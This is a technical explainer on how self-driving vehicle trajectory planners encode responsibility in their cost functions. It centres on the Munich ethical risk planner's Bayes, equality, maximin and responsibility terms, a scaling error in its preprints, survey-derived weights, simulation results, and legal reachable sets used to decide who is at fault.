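# Responsibility terms in the cost functions of self-driving vehicles: traffic rules, physical limits and learned allocations

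## What a trajectory planner minimises, and what responsibility can mean in it

A self-driving vehicle's trajectory planner sets the vehicle's position and speed for each moment of the next few seconds. This sequence of positions and speeds is called a trajectory. A common kind of planner generates many candidate trajectories, scores each one with a formula called a cost function, and selects the one with the lowest score. The cost function usually accounts for safety, comfort and progress towards the destination.

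Some planners include a responsibility term in the cost function. The term may give less weight to the risk to a cyclist who runs a red light, or it may divide the work of avoiding a collision between two drivers in proportions learned from human driving. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, objected that such terms capture "simplified notions" of responsibility and are not grounded in the definitions established in ethics and philosophy. Their objection raises the main question about these terms, which is whether a number in a cost function can represent anything people mean when they call someone responsible.

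### The planning loop

Driving software usually comes in modules. Perception builds a picture of the surroundings from sensor data, prediction estimates how other road users will move, planning chooses a trajectory, and control turns it into steering and braking. The vehicle doing the planning is the ego vehicle. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the loop for a planner developed at the Technical University of Munich:

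1. The planner samples candidates. It measures positions along a reference path, usually the centre line of the lane, and sideways from it. Then it combines a handful of sideways offsets with a handful of target speeds, so that five of each would give 25 candidates. Geisslinger fixed the horizon at 2.0 seconds, because longer ones took more computing time and brought no significant improvement.
2. For every other road user, a neural network predicts an expected position at each tenth of a second, with a spread of likely positions around it. How far that spread overlaps the space the ego vehicle would occupy gives a probability of collision.
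3. The planner sorts the candidates by whether they pass certain checks, such as physical feasibility, and computes the cost of those in the best available class.
4. The vehicle follows the cheapest candidate for one time step, and the loop starts again from the new position.

Because the planner restarts its optimisation at each step, it can revise its assessment of a road user. A cyclist who is breaking a rule at one step may be following it at the next, and the costs can change accordingly.

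FrenetiX, an open-source planner that *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses to drive simulated cars, runs essentially the same loop and lets the user define the cost function. Newer systems that learn to drive directly from sensor data still score trajectories. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) picks the trajectory with the highest learned score from a fixed vocabulary. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate a cost for each trajectory the vehicle could physically follow, in part because planners that output a path directly are hard to adapt to new safety constraints. A responsibility term likewise needs a place where an engineer can give one trajectory a higher cost than another.

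### Risk as probability times harm

The safety part of the score often rests on risk. In Geisslinger's definition, the risk R of a trajectory u at time t is

R(u, t) = p(u, t) × H(u, t),

where p is the probability of a collision and H the estimated harm to a person, both between 0 and 1. A likely scrape and an unlikely serious crash can therefore have the same risk. For the trajectory as a whole, Geisslinger takes the highest value of R over the two seconds, since the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent and combining them as if they were would be wrong.

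Harm is the harder quantity to pin down. Geisslinger fitted a curve to United States crash records and used the probability of injuries of grade three or worse on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale as the measure. The main input is the sudden change of velocity in the crash:

Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × (relative speed of A and B),

with m for mass. If a car of 1,500 kg meets a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The model also has a separate, steeper curve for people without a vehicle body around them. It leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

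Each candidate trajectory comes with a list of risks, one for each road user, and the designer must decide how to combine them. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested how much that decision matters in 683 simulated scenarios. At a T-junction, a planner that counted only the risk to the ego vehicle turned left ahead of an approaching car. When it also counted the risk to other road users, it stopped and let the car pass. Over all the scenarios, counting everyone's risk raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7 to 9 per cent and lowered every other road user's by 8 to 22 per cent. The researchers set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the ego vehicle's movements, so the percentages are less reliable than the change in behaviour.

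A self-driving car that accepted no risk of collision would never set off. The predicted probability of a pedestrian being at a given point falls with distance but never quite reaches zero, so almost any movement near other people carries some probability of a collision. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, give it as the reason a self-driving car must accept some residual risk. They point out that speed limits already trade safety against the flow of traffic, though nobody states how much of one is given up for the other.

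### How the weights decide

A cost function does write it down. The usual form is a weighted sum:

J(u) = w_R × risk + w_C × discomfort + w_P × lost progress.

A planner might measure discomfort as the squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) summed over the trajectory, and lost progress as the squared difference between the desired and planned speeds. The weights w put these different quantities on a common scale.

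Suppose the ego vehicle comes up behind a cyclist and has two candidate trajectories, overtaking or staying behind. The numbers below are invented. The only risk counted is the cyclist's, and discomfort and lost progress each have a weight of 1.

| | Overtake | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of collision | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Harm to the cyclist | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Discomfort | 0.2 | 0.3 |
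| Lost progress | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total cost if w_R = 20 | **0.50** | 0.72 |
| Total cost if w_R = 100 | 1.30 | **0.80** |

The vehicle overtakes when the weight on risk is 20 and stays behind when it is 100, with the switch at about 44.

Suppose now that the cyclist is riding where the law forbids it, and that the planner keeps the weight on safety at 100 but counts only 40 per cent of the cyclist's risk. The total cost is then 0.70 for overtaking and 0.74 for staying behind, so the vehicle overtakes. The chance of a collision and the resulting injury are the same as before. For this cyclist, the discount has the same effect as cutting the weight on safety from 100 to 40.

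### Constraint, cost or verdict

Responsibility can enter a planner as a constraint as well as a cost. A candidate trajectory that violates a constraint is ruled out. For traffic rules, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) explains that a designer can enforce a minimum following distance as an inequality, d ≥ d_min, and can turn rules that must sometimes be overridden into penalties in the cost function. A large enough gain in comfort or progress will always outweigh a penalty, but no gain makes up for violating the inequality. The penalties in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) stay near zero while a trajectory keeps to the rule and then grow roughly with the square of the violation, so ten times the excess speed incurs about a hundred times the penalty.

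Constraints give no basis for choosing a trajectory when every candidate violates them. Geisslinger's planner normally considers only trajectories below a maximum acceptable risk. If there are none, it compares all the candidates on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress.

Responsibility can also come in afterwards, when a benchmark evaluates a completed simulated drive. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses it at all of these points. Its system chooses between the proposals of a rule-based planner and a learned one. It first discards any proposal that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. It then scores the rest, with weights of 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort, and a predicted at-fault collision later on lowers the whole score. Finally, the nuPlan benchmark counts at-fault collisions over 1,118 scenarios. The combined system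 had 16, compared with 25 for each planner on its own. The fault check cannot account for the whole reduction, because both planners already had a weaker version of it and the new system also brakes about twice as hard in an emergency.

Le Large and colleagues modelled their score on the benchmark's own metrics, so a rule written for judging drives now helps to plan them. These rules are rough. In NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, the ego vehicle is at fault, according to *FlowR2A* (2026), if it hits something with its front, hits a stopped object, or has contact at its side while straddling lanes or outside the drivable area. If a cyclist touches the side of a car that is keeping to its lane, the car is therefore not at fault. Under the modified rules of *ReactBench-AD* (2026), the same contact is the car's fault if the car was moving, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) holds the ego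 vehicle responsible for every contact with a vulnerable road user, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist or other person without a protective vehicle body. Right of way plays no part in any of these criteria. According to *MORE* (2026), NAVSIM's second version waives a penalty if the human driver in the original recording broke the same criterion.

### Five senses of the word

Benchmarks speak of fault, planners of responsibility, and neither word has one meaning. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate several senses, building on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. With blame as an entry of its own, the list is:

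- Causal responsibility: a person's action was a cause of the outcome, though perhaps neither the only cause nor the main one.
- Role responsibility, or duty: a position brings tasks or obligations with it, as driving brings the obligation to look before turning.
- Moral responsibility: the person caused the outcome voluntarily, could have acted otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would happen.
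- Blame: the person also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care, and so deserves resentment or a demand for an apology.
- Legal liability: the law exposes someone to punishment or obliges them to pay compensation. Some forms, such as strict product liability, do not depend on fault.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes blame from moral responsibility because a definition of blame would also have to consider how bad the outcome was, whether the alternative would have been worse, and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently. Causing an outcome is also different from being to blame for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it.

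Porter and colleagues argue that causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and for liability. A planner is therefore poorly equipped to judge most of the kinds of responsibility listed. Its software can use sensor readings of position and speed to estimate who is influencing whom and sometimes who is breaking a rule, but those readings provide very little information about what a person knew or could have done instead. A cyclist on the wrong side of the line, for example, may be reckless or may be steering around a hole in the road.

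Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. If they are right, a formula that splits such responsibility between a human driver and the ego vehicle assigns a share to something that cannot bear it, and that share has to pass to a manufacturer, an operator or some other person or institution.

### Who created the risk, and who must act

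Asking what a person is responsible for can mean asking who was at fault or whose duty something is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Philosophers call the fault question backward-looking and the duty question forward-looking. On the road, the two can have different answers. George and colleagues imagine an automated vehicle that brakes abruptly because a child has walked into the road, with another car close behind. Deciding who created the risk of a rear-end collision means considering the child, the hard braking and the short gap that the following driver left. But the following driver is the one who must now act, since the child can do nothing about that car and the automated vehicle cannot stop braking without endangering the child.

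Responsibility terms divide in the same way. Some concern who created the danger, such as a discount on the risk of someone who has left their legal reachable set, the positions they could reach without breaking a rule. Others concern who must act. For example, methods built on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the traffic may approach an unsafe state, can divide the necessary braking and steering between road users. The formula alone does not always show which kind of responsibility is meant. Geisslinger concedes that attaching costs to irresponsible behaviour could look like punishment, and suggests a more positive reading, in which the term expresses a responsibility to avoid the collision, much as right-of-way rules do. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but the justification differs. A person who can no longer avoid a collision cannot meaningfully have a duty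 to avoid it, but would still be to blame for having caused the danger.

The backward-looking reading is stranger still because a planner scores collisions that have not happened, most of which never will. Porter and colleagues describe liability as arising only after actual harm, so during planning there is no liability for the number to measure. At most, the number could be a forecast of how a court would judge a crash that the vehicle can still prevent.

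## The responsibility term in the Munich risk planner

A planner from the Technical University of Munich uses a simple responsibility term. It multiplies each road user's risk by a factor between 0 and just under 1, depending on how responsible that person is for the danger, and subtracts the result from the trajectory's cost. Geisslinger and colleagues described the planner in two preprints in 2022 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. To their knowledge, it was the first ethical planning algorithm in line with the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles.

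Working through the cost function by hand reveals a scaling error in the preprints. When enough road users are nearby, the error can make the vehicle choose a trajectory that is more dangerous for the responsible person and no safer for anyone else.

### Checks before costs

The planner first sorts its candidate trajectories into four validity levels. From lowest to highest, these are trajectories that the vehicle could not physically follow, those that include a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk (R_max), and those that pass every check. The planner compares only the trajectories in the highest level that is not empty. If that is the top level, it adds up the costs for risk, comfort and progress. Otherwise, it uses only the risk cost, J_Risk.

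Responsibility is a component of J_Risk, so it can have the most influence when every available trajectory is bad. Comfort and progress no longer count then, and the planner compares trajectories only by who bears how much risk. The check against R_max counts everyone's risk in full, so a trajectory that puts a cyclist above the limit fails even if the cyclist is breaking the law. The responsibility discount can only affect the choice between trajectories at the same level.

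For the ego vehicle, the check combines the risks R_j of all its possible collisions and treats them as independent:

R = 1 − Π (1 − R_j).

Three possible collisions with a risk of 0.01 each give a combined risk of about 0.03. Geisslinger and colleagues combine risks this way only for the ego vehicle. They cite information asymmetry, presumably meaning that the ego vehicle has a poor view of the other dangers a nearby cyclist faces.

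They leave the value of R_max open. They think the safety of human drivers gives a first indication, but expect people to accept self-driving vehicles only if these are significantly safer. Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues (2023) tried to quantify an accepted risk in *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* by comparing self-driving vehicles with other kinds of transport. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they found that lower thresholds can reduce the risks in trajectory planning.

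The harm part of each risk depends on Δv, the change of velocity in the crash:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

This is a logistic curve, so harm starts low, rises steeply and levels off near 1. The coefficient c_area depends on where the impact lands. In the crash records behind the model, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues made the model symmetrical to remove this bias against front-seat passengers. They also chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

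### Three ways of adding up risk

J_Risk has four components, three of which apply to every road user in the same way, whoever caused the danger. In the formulas, |S_R| is the number of road users, including the ego vehicle.

- The Bayes cost is the average risk: J_B = Σ R_i / |S_R|.
- The equality cost is the average difference in risk between two road users: J_E = Σ |R_i − R_j| / [|S_R| (|S_R| − 1) / 2], with the sum running over all pairs.
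- The maximin cost is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely: J_M = (max H_i)^γ.

The maximin cost is based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off. It leaves out probability, so it would be far larger than the other two costs if the harm were not reduced by an exponent γ of at least 1. If γ is 5, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.03.

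Geisslinger invented three choices to show why a planner should not rely on one principle alone. Each choice has two options that affect the same two people.

| Option A | Option B | Bayes | Equality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person, no risk for the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each | A | B | B |
| Certain harm of 1.0 for both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one person, no risk for the other | B | A | B |
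| Certain harm of 0.6 for one person and 0.5 for the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each | B | B | A |

The equality principle gives the strangest result, rating the greatest possible harm to two people as better than a slight risk to only one of them, because the two suffer equally. Tolksdorf and colleagues report that the planner prompted debate over whether it takes some principles out of context, and over scenarios in which the principles directly oppose each other. A weighted sum does not remove such conflicts, but settles them according to its weights.

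### Weights from an online survey

The preprints leave the weights to be set by a future social consensus. Geisslinger later tried to measure such a consensus with an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Of its 273 participants, 247 remained after Geisslinger removed everyone who answered any question in less than two seconds.

Participants answered nine questions, none of which mentioned traffic. Each was a choice between two options that exposed two people to different probabilities and amounts of harm. Participants judged as outside observers. This setup was based on Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fairly when they do not know which position they will occupy.

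In one example, option A gives person 1 an 80 per cent chance of harm 0.6 and leaves person 2 safe. Option B gives person 1 a 70 per cent chance of harm 0.4 and person 2 a 20 per cent chance of harm 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 in both options. Option A has the higher equality cost, 0.48 against 0.08, and the lower maximin cost, 0.6 against 1.0. Both costs differ by 0.4 between the options, so anyone who picks A must put more weight on maximin than on equality.

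Each answer rules out some combinations of weights in this way. If the nine answers are consistent, the fitting procedure takes the centre of the region that remains. If they contradict each other, it takes the weights that come closest to satisfying all of them. Of the participants, 80.6 per cent gave consistent answers, whereas random answers would be consistent about 7 per cent of the time. On average, the weights were 53.5 per cent for Bayes, 34.7 per cent for maximin and 11.7 per cent for equality.

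The three principles therefore describe most of these participants' choices fairly well, but it is less clear that the averages represent a social consensus. Most participants were men between 20 and 30, most were German, and their maximin weights ranged over about 85 percentage points. The survey also doesn't fully match the planner. The example question only works out as intended if γ is 1, so participants were weighing plain harm. A planner with a larger γ applies their maximin weight to a much smaller number, which gives the principle less influence than they gave it.

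### Subtracting the responsible person's risk

The fourth component is the responsibility cost,

J_R(u) = Σ r_i(u) R_i(u), with 0 ≤ r_i < 1,

where r_i is the responsibility factor of road user i. The complete risk cost is

J_Risk = w_B (J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M.

J_R has a minus sign because it removes part of what the Bayes cost has already added. If a cyclist is partly responsible for a danger, some of the cyclist's risk is subtracted from the total, so trajectories that endanger the cyclist have a lower cost than they otherwise would. The term uses the Bayes weight w_B so that it is on the same scale as the cost it reduces. Geisslinger and colleagues say this ensures that the planner never favors a higher risk for a responsible person without any benefit. They keep r_i below 1 because at 1 the planner would ignore that person's risk altogether.

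The December 2022 preprint appears to have a misprint in this equation. It subtracts w_B J_B, which would cancel the Bayes cost and leave out responsibility. In the July version, Geisslinger and colleagues subtract w_B J_R, which fits the explanation in both versions.

A road user can receive a responsibility factor for breaking a traffic rule, for the mass of their vehicle, or for how much room they have to act. The preprints give no values for these factors. Geisslinger notes that failing to indicate seems less serious than running a red light, but leaves the numbers to future research. The Ethical Vehicle Experiment doesn't provide values either, because none of its questions mentioned who had caused the danger. A similar survey could ask about this. If someone judged a risk of 0.04 to a rule-breaker to be exactly as bad as a risk of 0.02 to a person who follows the rules, they would be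 applying a factor of 0.5 to the rule-breaker.

### An average minus a sum

The Bayes cost is an average over all road users, but the responsibility cost in the preprints is a plain sum. Taking the two together, the weight on the risk of road user i is

w_B (1/|S_R| − r_i).

With four road users, the Bayes cost gives each person's risk a weight of 0.25. Subtracting a responsibility factor r_i of 0.5 leaves a weight of −0.25, so the cost falls as that person's risk rises. The weight is negative whenever r_i exceeds 1/|S_R|, which is 0.5 with two road users, 0.25 with four and 0.05 with twenty.

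The planner gives every motorised road user a small responsibility factor for the mass they bring into traffic, however well they drive. On a street with twenty road users, even a law-abiding lorry driver with a factor of 0.1 would have a negative weight. Twenty is a realistic number, because some of the scenarios that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated contain more than twenty other road users.

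Geisslinger's 2024 version of the planner deals with this problem. Geisslinger warns there that the negative responsibility cost could exceed the positive costs, so that the vehicle would deliberately try to increase the responsible person's risk. That would be punishment, which is not the aim. The new version therefore divides the responsibility cost by the number of road users too:

J_Risk = w_B (J_B − J_R/|S_R|) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M.

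The combined weight becomes w_B (1 − r_i)/|S_R|, which is always positive. The term r_i is now the share of a person's risk that the planner leaves out of the average.

An invented example with four road users shows the difference. They are the ego vehicle, a cyclist with a responsibility factor of 0.5, and two others who are at no risk on any trajectory. The Bayes weight is 1, and the table leaves out the equality and maximin terms.

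| Trajectory | Ego risk | Cyclist's risk | Cost without discount | Cost in the preprints | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.0175 | −0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.00875 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0125 | −0.0075 | 0.0075 |

Suppose first that only A and B are available. The people in the ego vehicle face the same risk on both, and the cyclist is four times safer on B, so there is no reason to choose A. The planner still chooses A with the formula in the preprints, but it chooses B with the corrected formula.

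If the choice is between B and C, the planner chooses B without a discount because the total risk is lower. With the corrected discount it chooses C, which lowers the risk to the ego vehicle's occupants from 0.03 to 0.01 and raises the cyclist's from 0.01 to 0.04. As intended, the responsibility term makes the planner accept a total risk that is a quarter higher, because it treats the cyclist, who bears the increase, as responsible.

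### The costs without a discount

The equality and maximin costs still count the cyclist in full, so a factor of 0.5 does not halve the cyclist's influence on the decision. In the example, the equality cost is 0.025 for A, about 0.017 for B and about 0.022 for C, which favours B. The greatest possible harm is assumed to be the same on all three trajectories, so maximin makes no difference.

If equality has the same weight as Bayes, as in the preprints' simulations, it determines both choices. B narrowly beats A even with the scaling error, and B also beats C, so the corrected discount has no effect. With the survey's average weights, equality is too weak to determine either choice. The preprints' formula again ranks A above B, and the corrected formula ranks C above B, though only by about 1 per cent. The practical effect of a responsibility factor therefore depends heavily on weights unrelated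 to responsibility.

Equality can even bring the negative weight back. If one person has a lower risk than everyone else, raising that person's risk makes the distribution more equal and reduces the equality cost. In the corrected formula, the weight on this person's risk is

[w_B (1 − r_i) − 2w_E] / |S_R|.

With the survey weights, the cost function's overall weight on a person's risk is positive if that person has no responsibility factor and turns negative once the factor exceeds about 0.56. Suppose three road users each have a risk of 0.03 on both of two trajectories, while a lorry driver with a factor of 0.7 has a risk of 0.01 on one and 0.02 on the other. The planner chooses the second trajectory, although it is riskier for the driver and no safer for anyone else. Geisslinger's correction therefore rules out a negative weight in the Bayes and responsibility terms, but not in the cost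 function as a whole.

### A simulation without responsibility

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of driving situations for comparing planners. Some are recordings of real traffic, and researchers built others by hand to be dangerous. They compared the ethical version of the planner with a selfish version, which minimised only the ego vehicle's risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. All three left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users follow fixed trajectories and do not react to the ego vehicle.

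In such a simulation, a car can drive into the back of the ego vehicle without braking. Geisslinger shows a scenario in which the ego vehicle has to turn left between two oncoming cars because the car behind would otherwise hit it. The ego vehicle alone has to avoid collisions, whatever the traffic rules require of the others. A responsibility factor for the driver behind would have discounted that driver's risk for failing to brake, even though the failure only occurs because of how the simulation works.

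The scaling error therefore had no effect on the published results, but those results also provide no evidence that the responsibility term helps. Nevertheless, a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) presents variables for responsibility as part of the planner, alongside the maximum acceptable risk. The code is public, and the documentation of TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* explains how to repeat the 2,000 scenarios with the settings "ethical", "ego" and "standard". It also credits a bachelor thesis by Clemens Krispler on developing a principle of responsibility.

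Geisslinger and colleagues gave equal weights to the three principles they tested. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, since most of the others were close to zero. The ethical version posed about the same risks to the ego vehicle as the selfish one, and significantly lower risks to other road users, especially vulnerable ones.

Geisslinger then reran the scenarios with the average weights from the survey, and with each principle on its own. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes, where each person's harm in a crash ranges from 0 to 1. The figures for other road users include those for vulnerable road users.

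| Version | Ego vehicle | Other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The ethical version cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish one, from 3.41 to 1.50, while total harm hardly changed. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the ego vehicle, whose harm went up by 0.51. But harm to people in other vehicles, found by subtracting the figure for vulnerable road users from the figure for all other road users, went up by more, from 3.16 to 4.23. Much of the extra protection for pedestrians and cyclists seems to have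 come from shifting harm to other drivers, who had no say in how the ego vehicle was programmed.

Maximin is supposed to protect the worst-off, but it led to more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as the Bayes cost did. The likely reason is that it ignores probability, so it can accept a probable crash to avoid a slightly worse one that would almost never happen.

None of these differences is strong evidence on its own. The ego vehicle's increase of 0.51 is less than the harm of one crash at the top of the scale, and Geisslinger and colleagues note that there were few accidents. The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary traffic. Winning entries in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36 to 50 per cent of the tasks.

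Another weakness is the neural network that predicts where other road users will go, since every collision probability depends on it. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same network, WaleNet, and noticed that its predictions were often physically impossible and too confident, particularly for the first moments. They switched to a simpler model whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit. If the network made similar errors in the Munich simulations, the risks the planner distributed were partly wrong.

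### Two later planners without the term

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, took over most of the Munich cost function for a system called EthicAR. They kept the harm model and the Bayes, equality and maximin costs, but not the responsibility cost. They also changed how the costs influence the driving. EthicAR learns by trial and error in a simulator that replays real traffic data, and it receives rewards for speed and progress. Training looks for the behaviour π that solves

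max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of [J(π) − λ (D(π) − η)],

where J is the expected reward, D the expected ethical cost over time and η a limit on that cost. The multiplier λ grows when the cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Training therefore finds the exchange rate between risk and progress, which the designers of the Munich planner have to set by hand.

EthicAR's ethical cost treats all road users equally, though Li and Okhrin mention that a designer could give vulnerable ones more weight. Their reward already deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Both adjustments depend on how easily a person gets hurt, not on how that person has behaved.

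The planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues drops equality and maximin as well as responsibility. It has an egoistic cost J_e, which averages the risks that other road users pose to the ego vehicle, and an altruistic cost J_a, which averages the risks that the ego vehicle poses to them. The collective cost is the mean of the two:

J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2.

A given amount of risk counts the same whoever bears it, so this is close to the Munich planner's Bayes cost. Unlike the Munich planner, this one estimates each risk from the point of view of the person exposed to it. The ego vehicle may know exactly where it is going while the driver in the next lane does not, and the risk then looks greater to that driver.

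Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for ignoring such differences in uncertainty and crash severity. They are right about uncertainty but wrong about severity, because the Munich harm model assigns the lighter party the larger change of velocity and has a separate curve for people not enclosed in a vehicle.

In their simulations, the collective cost did at least as well on overall risk as the egoistic one. Minimising only the altruistic cost worked worst, because it put the ego vehicle at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost did. Most of this evidence comes from T-junctions, which made up 547 of the 683 scenarios. As in the Munich work, the other road users did not react to the ego vehicle, so a responsibility term would have been just as hard to test.

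The point of view affected how the ego vehicle merged into a line of cars. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were less certain. Such a planner can take extra care around a driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle in the blind spot, whereas a responsibility term might give less weight to the risk to that driver because they had not looked.

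## Finding who is responsible with legal and physical reachable sets

The Munich planner must determine who would be responsible for a possible collision before it can discount anyone's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues propose a check based on traffic rules. The planner predicts where the ego vehicle and another road user might collide, then checks whether that road user could get there legally. If so, they have broken no rule and are not responsible on that ground.

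The check relies on reachable sets, which contain every position a road user could occupy at a given time. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed them for road traffic to prove that a planned trajectory cannot hit anyone who obeys the law. An overly large set does little harm in that use, because it only makes the vehicle brake more often than necessary. But when a planner uses the set to assign responsibility, the same error causes it to treat a rule-breaker as law-abiding.

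### From position and speed to a set

Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, define the reachable set by considering everything a driver could do with the steering wheel and pedals. In symbols,

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀ and u(s) ∈ U for all s from 0 to t },

where x is the road user's position and velocity, X₀ contains all the starting values that fit the sensor readings, u is the acceleration in any direction, and U contains the accelerations the vehicle can manage.

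Computing this set exactly would take too long on the road. Althoff and Magdici instead compute simpler sets that are certain to contain the exact one, and keep only the area where they overlap. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the calculation for a point two seconds ahead goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a circle. Its centre is where the car would be at constant velocity, and its radius is ½ a_max t², where a_max is the greatest possible acceleration. With a limit of 8 m/s², the centre is 20 m ahead and the radius is 16 m, so the circle runs from 4 m to 36 m ahead.
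2. Exclude reversing. The car could only be 4 m ahead if it stopped and then backed up. Braking at 8 m/s² stops it after 1.25 seconds and 6.25 m, so the set starts there.
3. Allow for the engine. Above a certain speed, engine power limits acceleration more than tyre grip does. If the car can only speed up at 5 m/s², the front of the set moves back from 36 m to 20 + ½ × 5 × 2² = 30 m.
4. Apply the road map. The map consists of short lane segments, each linked to the segments a driver could enter next. The program follows every fork and permitted lane change, and removes everything off the road. It measures distance along the inside of each bend, because drivers can cut corners.
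5. Add the length and width of the car, with a margin for measurement error.

The program does this for short time intervals rather than single moments, so it can't miss a collision in between. Althoff and Magdici compared their sets with recordings of real traffic and found no movement outside them.

### What the law removes

Most traffic rules enter the calculation as further cuts. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, take theirs mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Their main legal limits are:

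- Speed: the set leaves out positions that a driver could only reach by exceeding the speed limit, multiplied by an adjustable "speeding factor" of at least 1.
- Lanes: drivers may not leave the road or change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic.
- Priority: drivers may not enter a junction against a red light or when someone else has right of way.
- Safe distance: drivers may not follow the ego vehicle too closely or merge too close in front of it.

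The ban on reversing in step 2 is also one of these rules, although hardly any driver could stop and change into reverse within two seconds anyway. A designer can switch most of the rules on or off individually. Leaving a rule out makes the set larger, so it still contains all legal behaviour.

However, removing the forbidden positions doesn't remove all illegal behaviour. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (*Fully Automated Verification* (2023)) shows this with a car approaching a no-passing sign. The area left after removing the forbidden positions was larger than the area the car could reach while obeying the rules throughout, because some legal positions can only be reached by breaking a rule.

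### The inside-or-outside test

Suppose the car from the example is 20 m before a red light. After two seconds, it can physically be anywhere from 6.25 m to 30 m ahead of its current position. It may not legally pass the light, so its legal reachable set runs from 6.25 m to 20 m. The table shows how the test classifies three predicted collisions, ignoring the size of the car.

| Collision after 2 seconds | Physically reachable | Legally reachable | Result |
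|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m ahead | Yes | Yes | The driver is not responsible |
| 25 m ahead | Yes | No | The driver is responsible |
| 35 m ahead | No | No | The collision cannot happen |

At 15 m, the driver may be slowing down for the light. At 25 m, the driver must have run it. The collision at 35 m would require more acceleration than the car can produce.

Geisslinger and colleagues say that a collision outside the legal set is either impossible or the road user's responsibility. To tell these cases apart, the planner also needs the physical set. The distinction matters because the planner's neural network often makes physically impossible predictions, as Tolksdorf and colleagues found. With only the legal set, the planner could discount a driver's risk for an impossible collision at 35 m, when it should set the collision's probability to zero.

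The simple cut at 20 m also leaves the legal set slightly too large. A car more than about 19.3 m ahead after two seconds would be going too fast to stop before the light, so a driver who reaches the last 0.7 m of the set is certain to break the law a moment later.

At higher speeds the legal set can be empty. At 20 m/s, a car under full braking still travels 24 m in two seconds, which takes it past the light. Every collision that could happen at that moment then counts as the driver's responsibility. That seems fair if the driver was speeding towards a light that had been red for some time, but less so if the light is in the wrong place on the planner's map.

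### Online verification

Althoff's group uses legal sets to check trajectories while the vehicle is moving, a method called online verification. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software checks three to six seconds ahead, on the assumption that everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

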